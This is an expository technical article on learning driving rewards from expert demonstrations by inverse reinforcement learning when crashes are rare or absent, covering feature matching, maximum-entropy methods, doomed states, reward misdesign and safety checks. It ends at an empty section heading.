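# Learning a safety reward from demonstrations when dangerous events are rare

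## Rewards, demonstrations and rare unsafe events

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a machine learning method that infers what an expert is trying to achieve from recordings of the expert at work. It produces a reward, which assigns a number to each situation, high for good ones and low for bad ones. An artificial agent then tries to maximise the long-run sum of these numbers. The method suits tasks such as driving, where most adults can demonstrate good performance but almost nobody can define it with a formula. Safety is harder to learn this way because good experts seldom have accidents, so their recordings contain very little about the events the agent most needs to avoid.

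*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a neural network that Waymo, the self-driving car company, trained on 30 million examples of real expert driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The data contained no collisions. A network that only imitated this driving would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or run into it, when it could have edged past. Part of the cause was drift, in which small errors add up and carry the car into positions the experts never got into. Bansal and colleagues also point to the lack of collisions in the data, which leaves the idea of avoiding them only "implicit", so it generalises badly.

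Newer systems still have this weakness. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, examined the crashes of the driving planner DiffusionDrive on a benchmark of dangerous scenes. In 95.9% of the crashes, the system had reliably detected the obstacle but still planned a bad path. The researchers attribute this to dangerous encounters being so rare in driving logs that planners hardly ever train on them.

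A learner can infer from a driving record with no pedestrian collisions that good drivers avoid hitting pedestrians. It is much harder to infer from the same record how bad a collision would be, or how close a car can get to a pedestrian before a collision becomes unavoidable.

ChauffeurNet started from behavioural cloning, in which the learner fits a function from each recorded situation to what the expert did there. In IRL, the learner first infers the reward that the expert appears to be maximising, then searches for behaviour that scores well on it, including in situations the expert never met. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into these direct and indirect approaches. They trace the indirect approach to Kalman's 1964 work in control theory and to Stuart Russell, who posed the problem for machine learning in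 a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. A choice is necessary because many rewards qualify. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviours are equally good.

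### The decision process and its features

Most work on IRL describes the task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (where the car is, how fast it is going, where the other cars are), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process also includes a distribution of starting states, a reward $R(s)$ for each state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

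A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert doing the task. In IRL, the learner has the demonstrations and knows every part of the decision process except the reward.

Searching among all conceivable rewards would be hopeless, so the standard move is to describe each state by a short list of measured properties, or features, $\phi_1(s), \dots, \phi_k(s)$. One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise; another might be 1 during a collision. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

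$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

The unknown part has shrunk to the weights $w$. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this form to derive a quantity that recurs throughout the subject, the feature counts of a policy (their own term is "feature expectations"):

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

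Each entry of $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of one feature over the states that the policy visits. Because the reward is linear in the features, with weights $w$, the policy's expected long-run reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same expected reward for any weights. Summing the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging over the demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's feature counts.

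Abbeel and Ng tried learning a reward from demonstrations in a highway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in a "nice" style whose highest priority was to avoid collisions, and the simulator recorded ten states a second. The scaled feature counts from that drive were 0.5983 for the right lane, 0.2033 for the middle lane and 0.0000 for collisions. Because the collision count was zero, the driver's own score would have been the same with a collision weight of −0.1 or −1,000.

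The algorithm did nonetheless give collisions a negative weight, −0.0767. It picks weights by comparing the expert with other candidate policies, and collisions distinguish a policy that hits cars from this driver. The comparison doesn't determine how bad an unsafe event is relative to ordinary losses such as delay. The right lane received a weight of +0.0318, so on those two weights alone, about a quarter of a second in the right lane cancels out a tenth of a second in collision. That is a strange valuation to attribute to a driver whose first concern was not to crash. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only the behaviour, not the weights, and here the behaviour was fine, with a collision count of 0.0001 for the learned policy. Perhaps that is because speed was fixed in the simulator and the car could always leave the road to avoid other cars. If there were also a sizeable reward for arriving early,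 a weight of −0.0767 might not be enough to prevent collisions.

### Unsafe events, costs and constraints

An unsafe event, from here on, means entering a state that the agent must avoid, such as a collision. One way to represent such events is inside the reward, as a feature with a large negative weight. The other is to keep a separate account. A cost function $c(s,a)$ scores how unsafe each state or action is, apart from the reward; the simplest version is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a cost function and a threshold $\epsilon$ added, and the agent's problem becomes

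$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \epsilon.$$

The second half is a constraint, a limit on unsafe events that the policy must respect even if breaking it would earn more reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which attempts to infer the constraints an expert obeys, usually with the task reward already known.

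If the threshold $\epsilon$ and the lowest possible cost are both zero, the constraint is hard, and no run may incur any cost. If $\epsilon$ is larger, the constraint is soft, and Liu and colleagues note that the agent may then visit extremely costly states as long as it is unlikely to reach them. For example, if a crash costs 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and we ignore discounting, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies the constraint.

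In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object to expected costs because an expected total spreads the danger of one moment over the whole journey, whereas a car has to keep its distance at every moment, not just on average. They propose looking at the worst moment of the journey instead, which is the natural way to describe a car that is braking too late.

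### Doomed states

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, $400/16$). If a stationary lorry blocks the whole road 20 metres ahead, the car will hit it about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 9 metres per second, even with the brakes fully on. Before the collision, a camera would show a clear gap in front of the car.

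A state is doomed if it is still safe but no policy can avoid a later unsafe event. Papers often use the term "infeasible" for such states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) and *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) use "irrecoverable".

Yu and colleagues make it precise with a function $h(s)$ that is positive when a state breaks the safety requirement and zero or negative when it doesn't. The best that any policy can do from a state $s$ is

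$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

the worst violation along the run, under the policy that makes this worst violation as small as possible. For the car, let $h$ be two metres minus the gap to the lorry, so that coming closer than two metres counts as unsafe. With a gap of 30 metres, $h$ is −28, and a driver who brakes at once stops 5 metres short, so $V_h^*$ is −3 and the state is feasible. At 20 metres $h$ is still a comfortable −18, but $V_h^*$ is positive. That combination, $h(s) \le 0$ and $V_h^*(s) > 0$, is what makes a state doomed.

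*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) keeps this definition and gives each region its own objective. The agent maximises reward subject to the constraint in feasible states, but only tries to make the violation small in infeasible ones. Our driver should still brake even when a collision is unavoidable, because hitting the lorry at 9 metres per second is better than hitting it at 20.

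The definition assumes the best possible driver, and a learner is less capable. At 30 metres, a policy that brakes half a second late covers 10 metres first, which puts it in the doomed state just described. Each policy therefore has its own feasible region, which can be no larger than the best policy's. A half-trained imitator can be unable to avoid a crash in situations that an expert passes through routinely. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial that uses emergency braking as a numerical example, describes a policy's region as typically starting small and growing during training.

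What does this mean for a dataset? Suppose someone has cut a driving log into short clips, and one clip ends a second after the car reached the 20-metre mark. The clip shows no collision, yet every state in its last second is doomed. Labelling each of those states "safe" would be correct and badly misleading. Nor does calculation rescue the label. The usual way to compute $V_h^*$, when each action leads to one definite next state, is the recursion

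$$V_h^*(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\; \min_a V_h^*(s')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. In words, a state is as bad as the worse of two things: its own condition, and the best future available from it. Danger spreads backwards through this formula from states where $h$ is positive. If the data have no such state, and the calculation stays within the data, there is nothing to spread.

In a doomed state, an unsafe event such as a crash is already inevitable. A complete recording of a run that enters a doomed state must therefore include the crash, so a set of complete recordings without crashes contains no doomed states. The learner then has no examples of crashes or of the last stretch of road before them.

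Looking ahead with a model of the car would help if disaster follows soon enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that a violation comes within some fixed number of steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. Looking 2.5 seconds ahead is enough for the braking car, but an oil tanker would need many minutes.

### What "rare" can mean

*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes expert driving data as having abundant successful manoeuvres, while failures and recoveries are "comparatively scarce". Researchers often report this scarcity without explaining its cause. Unsafe events can be missing from a dataset because they rarely happen, because someone discarded them, or because no one is allowed to cause them, and collecting more data of the same kind helps in only some of these cases.

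*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) concerns events that are so rare in the world that most of the available data carry little information about them. At human levels of safety, there is roughly one fatality per hundred million miles of driving. Collecting more data works for such events, but slowly. Liu and Feng argue that near misses are useful records as well as crashes. A near miss in which the driver avoided a crash shows what success looks like in the same circumstances, and a learner needs examples of both success and failure.

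Other unsafe events happen often enough to be recorded but are left out of the demonstrations. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, observe that human experts tend to perform only successful demonstrations. In their test case, an agent must cross a small grid, and the expert policy enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps 24.6% of the time. Yet none of the 10,000 demonstrations contains an unsafe cell, whereas about 2,500 would in an unselected sample. Chance can't explain that difference, so the demonstrations must have been selected. The remedy is simple in principle, since it only requires keeping the unsafe runs.

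Experimenters sometimes filter out unsafe data on purpose. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies offline learning, which means learning from a fixed dataset without trying actions in the environment. It compares performance across 17 tasks when 10%, 20%, 50% or all of a benchmark's unsafe data is kept. This imitates an edited dataset fairly well, but it imitates a world in which the failures never happened less well, because experimenters there would have no full dataset to compare with.

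Some unsafe events are also too harmful to demonstrate deliberately. Zhou and Li point out that an expert often can't demonstrate how a task fails, because the failure may do irrecoverable damage, such as wrecking the vehicle. If the failure would hurt a person, staging it is also unethical, whatever the budget. Collisions with pedestrians are rare, and although a large enough fleet will eventually record one by accident, nobody may stage another to see what the car should have done.

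## The case for inferring a reward instead of tuning it by hand

Researchers learn rewards from demonstrations despite these gaps because writing a reward by hand is hard too. Abbeel and Ng list some of what a highway driver has to balance: a safe following distance, space from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A hand-written reward needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they didn't believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well". They report that engineers often tweak the weights until the robot behaves as intended.

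The case for IRL rests on three claims: hand-written rewards leave things out or give them the wrong weight, experts already make the trade-offs we want, and a reward still applies in situations the expert never met, where copying the expert's action may make no sense.

### What goes wrong with hand-written rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers on training driving agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They studied ten of the rewards in detail, often by writing to their designers. Their simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rather the car stayed parked, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher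 score.

The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA shows how this happens. According to Knox and colleagues, the car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses up to 0.00002 points for collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash also ends the run, so the car forfeits the points for the rest of the route. But a car that drives 500 metres and then crashes still scores about 500 points more than a parked car, which earns nothing.

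Two rewards passed this check, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car would have to crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, the break-even point is the success rate $p$ at which

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

In their illustration, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected reward at a success probability of $p = 0.25$, or three crashes for every success. If the route is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers, for each crash, a third of a kilometre on successful trips and half a kilometre before the crash. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked if the car averages more than 0.83 km per crash.

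One of the two rewards that passed comes from Isele and colleagues (2018), who wrote it for crossing intersections. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second, so waiting out a 20-second time limit loses 1 point. If we ignore the small penalty for time spent crossing, going and waiting score equally when the probability of crossing safely is $p = 9/11$. Going therefore scores better than waiting even for a car that crashes on 18% of its attempts.

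None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the most cautious of them, driving would still beat staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

Some errors come from the choice of features. A reward with no term for passenger comfort does not penalize harsh braking. Measuring progress as the share of the route completed gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway and to a taxi that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the taxi that cancels.

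All eight teams who described their design process adjusted the reward's terms or weights by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit only the learning algorithm and length of training that the team used. Hand-written rewards remain common. Designers usually build the rewards for car following and lane keeping around quantities such as the desired speed, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

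A low collision penalty may be reasonable early in training, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The nine rewards come from research papers published between 2017 and 2020, so they may be weak evidence of what car companies use.

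Still, the analysis is good evidence that capable researchers get driving rewards badly wrong, but it isn't evidence that a learned reward would be better. Knox and colleagues note that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, which would make learning it unnecessary. They suggest putting learned rewards through the same checks.

### Matching the expert's feature counts

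According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), examples of expert driving are readily available and "already reflect the rules and preferences we wish to encode", although imperfect experts remain a central concern in IRL. If the experts are good, we only need to infer the reward weights from their driving.

Abbeel and Ng do this by comparing the expert's feature counts, $\mu_E$, with those of a growing list of candidate policies.

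1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, as a vector $w$ of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every candidate so far by the largest possible margin:
$$t = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\; \min_j\; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j).$$
3. If the margin $t$ is no larger than a small tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, treat $w \cdot \phi(s)$ as the reward, solve for the policy that maximises it, add that policy to the list of candidates, and go back to step 2.

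In the first round there is only one candidate, and the best $w$ points from the candidate's feature counts to the expert's. If the candidate hits cars all the time, the new weights penalise collisions. The next policy might avoid cars by driving on the verge, and the weights then shift to penalise that as well. The algorithm stops when no choice of weights makes the expert clearly better than every candidate.

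At that point, whatever the expert's true weights are, at least one candidate does almost as well as the expert. The designer can look through the candidates and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did after 30 rounds in their driving simulator. Alternatively, the agent can choose a candidate at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature counts within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. If $\tilde\pi$ is this mixture and $w^*$ the true weights, then

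$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The agent performs about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, without anyone having to identify that standard. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents this as the way around the ambiguity of rewards.

The last step of the inequality assumes that $w^*$ has length at most 1. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) objects that this hides an assumption about the scale of the features, and that the guarantee holds only if the learner's scaling matches the true one. The objection matters most for severe events. If the learner's collision count is 0.001 higher than the expert's, the learner loses 0.001 points when the true collision weight is −1. When the weight is −1,000, it loses 1 point,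 which might be more than the rest of the reward combined.

The method also copies bad trade-offs as readily as good ones. One of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrators drove in a "nasty" style, hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of +0.2340, and the learned policy had a collision count of 0.1332, slightly above the demonstrator's 0.1167. The claim that experts already make the right trade-offs therefore depends on whose driving goes into the dataset.

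### Maximum-entropy IRL

Matching feature counts doesn't settle how the agent should behave, because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by working with probabilities of whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. Among all the distributions whose average feature counts match the expert's, they choose the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" means. When each action leads to one definite next state, that distribution has the form

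$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)},$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along trajectory $\tau$, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of $e^{\,w \cdot f(\tau)}$ over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. A clumsy demonstration is therefore improbable under the model but not impossible, which suits human drivers.

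The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. If $\bar f_E$ is the average of $f(\tau)$ over the demonstrations, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

$$L(w) = w \cdot \bar f_E - \log Z(w), \qquad \nabla L(w) = \bar f_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\, f(\tau).$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. A feature's weight goes up if the expert's trajectories contain more of it than the learner's, and down if they contain less. When the counts agree, the weights stop changing. For a feature that never occurs in the demonstrations, such as collisions, the expert's count is zero, so the gradient depends only on how often the feature occurs in the learner's trajectories.

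Suppose a car is catching up with slower traffic and can follow closely, ease off or brake hard. We score each option for progress, discomfort and closeness to other cars. In ten demonstrations, the expert eases off eight times, follows closely once and brakes hard once. The weights on these scores all start at zero, so the learner initially gives each option a probability of one third.

| | Progress | Discomfort | Closeness |
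|---|---|---|---|
| Follow closely | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Ease off | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Brake hard | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Expert's average | 0.780 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Learner's average | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Gradient (expert minus learner) | +0.047 | −0.140 | −0.140 |
| Weights after a step of size 5 | +0.233 | −0.700 | −0.700 |

Under the new weights, easing off scores $0.233 \times 0.8 - 0.7 \times 0.2 - 0.7 \times 0.2 = -0.093$, following closely scores −0.467 and braking hard scores −0.607. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum gives easing off a probability of 44%, following closely 30% and braking hard 26%. The learner's average closeness is now 0.388, still well above the expert's 0.260, while its discomfort has fallen to 0.349. The next update therefore lowers the closeness weight more than the discomfort weight. The updates fit the trade-off between closeness and discomfort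 to the expert's behaviour, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

With three options we can add up the trajectories directly, but a road network has far too many. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the possible end states to find the total weight of all the paths that start at each state. These totals give the probability of each action. A forward pass then uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the learner's feature counts.

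They applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by its roads and turns, then used the learned reward to predict unseen routes from their start and end points. On average, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The fastest-route model is in effect a hand-written reward with a single term, so this comparison is a fair test of the case for IRL. However, the test measured only how well the reward predicted taxi drivers' routes, and none of the features concerned collisions.

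*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) extended the approach by replacing the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network. By 2022, a variant called maximum causal entropy had become the most popular form of IRL (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

### Reusing a reward in new conditions

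Abbeel and Ng justify learning a reward by saying that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Blindly repeating an expert's path down a highway would fail because the traffic is different every time, but a preference for not hitting cars applies in any traffic.

They tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with rewards in a few regions and 30% of moves going in a random direction. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations. An imitator that copied the expert's action in states where it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. The agent could use the inferred reward to choose actions in cells the expert had never visited. But the environment stayed the same throughout, and the algorithm had full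 knowledge of how actions worked in it.

Transfer is harder when the dynamics change, so that the same action leads to different results. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations from a single environment only partly determine the reward. Such demonstrations can't show the rewards in states that the agent can't reach there. They also can't reveal potential shaping, in which the agent gets a bonus for entering each state and loses it on leaving. These bonuses cancel out over a trip, except at the two ends, so they don't affect what the expert does.

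Bonuses that cancel out in one setting can change which actions the reward favours in another. Suppose a learner has added the average bonus for each action on a dry road to the reward for that action. On ice, the same steering movement takes the car to a different place, so the bonuses no longer cancel and the reward favours the wrong actions.

Watching the expert in more than one environment can resolve the ambiguity. Earlier work showed that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough. Villin and colleagues add a way to choose among the available dynamics: their learner first cycles through all of them, then requests demonstrations wherever they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

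So researchers can state the conditions under which a reward is reusable, and can sometimes arrange them. In a driving simulator, for example, they can vary the road surface between demonstrations, while a company that learns from its fleet's ordinary driving is limited to the conditions its drivers encountered.

### DriveIRL in Las Vegas

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at Motional, a self-driving car company, used a learned reward to drive a real car in dense city traffic, which they describe as a first. Their 2022 paper, *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls the system DriveIRL. Its data consist of about 556 hours of expert driving in central Las Vegas, in 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each. The team mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic well, so they removed scenarios with lane changes.

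DriveIRL plans in three stages. A hand-written module generates candidate trajectories along the route, usually 50 to 150, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. An optional hand-written safety filter discards any that could lead to a collision. A neural network with about 88,700 adjustable parameters then scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The network learns with the maximum-entropy likelihood above, but the sum in $Z(w)$ runs only over the candidates. Its inputs are features such as time to collision, the distance and speed of the car ahead, and the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

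The team compared DriveIRL with two simple planners on 3,000 test scenarios. One was the Intelligent Driver Model, a well-known hand-written formula for following the car ahead. The other kept to its lane at constant speed.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score | Deviation from the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.815 | 2.20 |
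| DriveIRL without filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.830 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.898 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.992 | 3.96 |

The learned reward's clearest advantage is that it matches the human driver more closely, with about half the deviation of the hand-written formula. The gap in collisions is small, at 0.3% against 0.5%, or about six in 3,000 scenarios if the rates count scenarios. The other cars in the test replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the planner, so some collisions may be artificial.

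Two further experiments show how much the learned score's safety depended on the engineers' decisions. Removing the time-to-collision feature raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%. DriveIRL also learns from the candidate trajectory closest to the expert's path, which can be unsafe even when the expert's path is safe. When the team stopped removing possibly unsafe candidates before making this match, the collision rate rose to 3.6%. Even the version without a safety filter therefore depends on human judgement about which trajectories are dangerous.

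On the Las Vegas Strip, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, through heavy traffic, abrupt cut-ins and hotel pick-up zones. The safety driver took over in zones where the test rules required it, and twice (about once every 4.4 autonomous miles) because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it. The trial shows that a learned reward can handle ordinary city traffic, but twenty miles is far too short to draw any conclusions about rare crashes.

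*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later Motional paper that shares several authors with the first, is more critical. It reports that DriveIRL drove comfortably and in a human-like way but had some of the safety problems of direct imitation, and that the safety driver had to take over multiple times. It also says that the rule-based filter made DriveIRL substantially safer.

### What researchers now claim for learned driving rewards

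Recent surveys still make the original case for IRL. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes extracting objectives from data as a significant advantage of IRL, because human drivers make complex trade-offs between speed, comfort, safety and social norms. It recommends learned rewards for simulating realistic traffic, which requires reproducing human habits, including bad ones. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) also credits IRL with avoiding the difficulty of defining rewards by hand, but identifies reward ambiguity as the main problem with Abbeel and Ng's method.

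The engineers at Motional claim less for learned rewards. Phan-Minh and colleagues wanted the learned part of DriveIRL to focus on things that are hard to specify, such as speed profiles and clearances, and used hand-written modules to rule out obviously unsafe behaviour. Tomov and colleagues trained their scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving, more than twice as much as DriveIRL had, but they too say it is mainly for comfort, and they rely on a search algorithm for safety and progress.

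## Why demonstrations without failures can produce an unsafe reward

Motional's engineers put hand-written safety modules around a reward learned from good driving. Without such modules, a reward learned this way can be unsafe for three reasons. First, dangerous and harmless states can look alike to the learner if the expert visited neither (call this the location gap). Second, the learner may have nothing to contrast with the expert's behaviour, because standard methods penalise an event the expert avoids only if the learner runs into it during training (the contrast gap). Third, even a learner that can identify what to avoid may be unable to infer how bad it is, because an expert who always avoids accidents shows only that an accident is worse than the trouble of avoiding it (the severity gap).

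### Location: telling dangerous states from harmless ones

Zhou and Li used an eight-by-eight grid world. The agent starts in the upper-left corner and has to reach the lower-right corner. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, but 20% of the time it moves at random instead. Some cells are unsafe. The learner represents every cell by four features, which measure how close the cell is to the two cells with the highest true rewards and to the two with the lowest.

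The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations enters one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm used these demonstrations to learn a reward that was high near the goal and low elsewhere, with little difference between the unsafe cells and their neighbours. A path through the unsafe cells therefore scored about as well as a path around them. The learned policy has an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, more than three times the expert's.

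The features were sufficient here, since Zhou and Li later used them to learn a reward that did mark the unsafe cells. The demonstrations contained nothing that would lead the algorithm to use the features that way. In other tasks, the features can leave out the danger entirely. For example, a driving reward that depends only on speed, lane and the gap to the car ahead gives the same score to an empty street and to a street with a child about to step off the kerb, whatever its weights are.

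The experiment doesn't show how much of the 82.6% comes from missing failures, because the dataset contained only successful runs and the algorithm wasn't also trained on an unselected sample. The stopping rule was also loose. In their experiments, Zhou and Li accept a policy when its feature counts are within 10 of the expert's, and with their discount factor of 0.99 a single count can be at most 100. A policy could pass that test and still take a rather different route from the expert's.

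The same pattern appeared in two standard control tasks, though. In one, the agent keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It is unsafe for the pole to lean more than 20 degrees while the cart is more than 0.3 units off centre on the same side. After 2,000 safe demonstrations, the learned policy had a 49.1% chance of an unsafe state. In the other task, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. There is a speed limit near each of the two peaks. The policy learned from 2,000 demonstrations that obeyed the limits broke one with probability 69.2%, because it raced up the left slope to store as much energy as possible. This result is weaker evidence because the algorithm failed to match the expert's feature counts in 50 rounds, so the policy may just be a poor imitation.

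### Counterexamples from a model checker

Zhou and Li use a model checker to supply the missing failures. This program takes a policy and the transition probabilities and calculates how likely the policy is to break a stated rule.

1. The designer writes the rule as a formula, such as "the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most 20%", and supplies one policy that obeys it. This can be a useless policy, such as staying in the first cell forever.
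2. The learner finds a reward and a policy from the demonstrations, as Abbeel and Ng do.
3. The model checker calculates the policy's probability of breaking the rule.
4. If the policy passes, it joins the list of candidates. If it fails, a second program produces a counterexample, which is a set of paths into unsafe states whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
5. The learner chooses new weights, finds the policy that maximises the new reward, and returns to step 3.

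In step 5, the learner wants the expert to outscore the candidates and the candidates to outscore the counterexamples. If $\mu_{\text{cex}}$ stands for the feature counts of a counterexample, the learner looks for the weights that maximise the smallest value of

$$w \cdot \left[k\,(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)\,(\mu_{\tilde\pi} - \mu_{\text{cex}})\right],$$

where $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ range over the candidates. With $k = 1$ this is Abbeel and Ng's method. Each time a policy fails the check, the algorithm lowers $k$ and so gives more weight to staying away from the counterexamples. After a policy passes, $k$ goes back to 1. The search ends when a safe policy comes close enough to the expert, or when lowering $k$ further no longer helps. In that case the algorithm returns the safe candidate closest to the expert.

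On the grid, this produced a policy with a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell when the limit was 20%, and 4.2% when the limit was 5%. Both are safer than the expert, which would itself have failed either test. The cart-pole results show what the extra safety costs:

| Cart-pole policy | Probability of an unsafe state | Average steps before the pole falls (maximum 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 |
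| Limit of 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest possible policy lets the pole fall immediately, so the cart never leaves the middle. In the valley, a limit of 30% produced a policy that broke the speed limits 18.9% of the time and took 64 steps to get out, compared with 54 for the policy learned from demonstrations alone. With a limit of 20%, the car never reached the top within the 66 steps allowed.

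The method guarantees that the final policy obeys the rule and that its feature counts are at least as close to the expert's as the initial policy's were. But the guarantee holds only for the transition model that the checker uses, which Zhou and Li had to build from sampled data for the cart and the car. The designer also has to specify which states are unsafe, because the demonstrations don't show where they are. Doing this by hand is feasible for a few cells on a grid but much harder for a city street.

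### Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous

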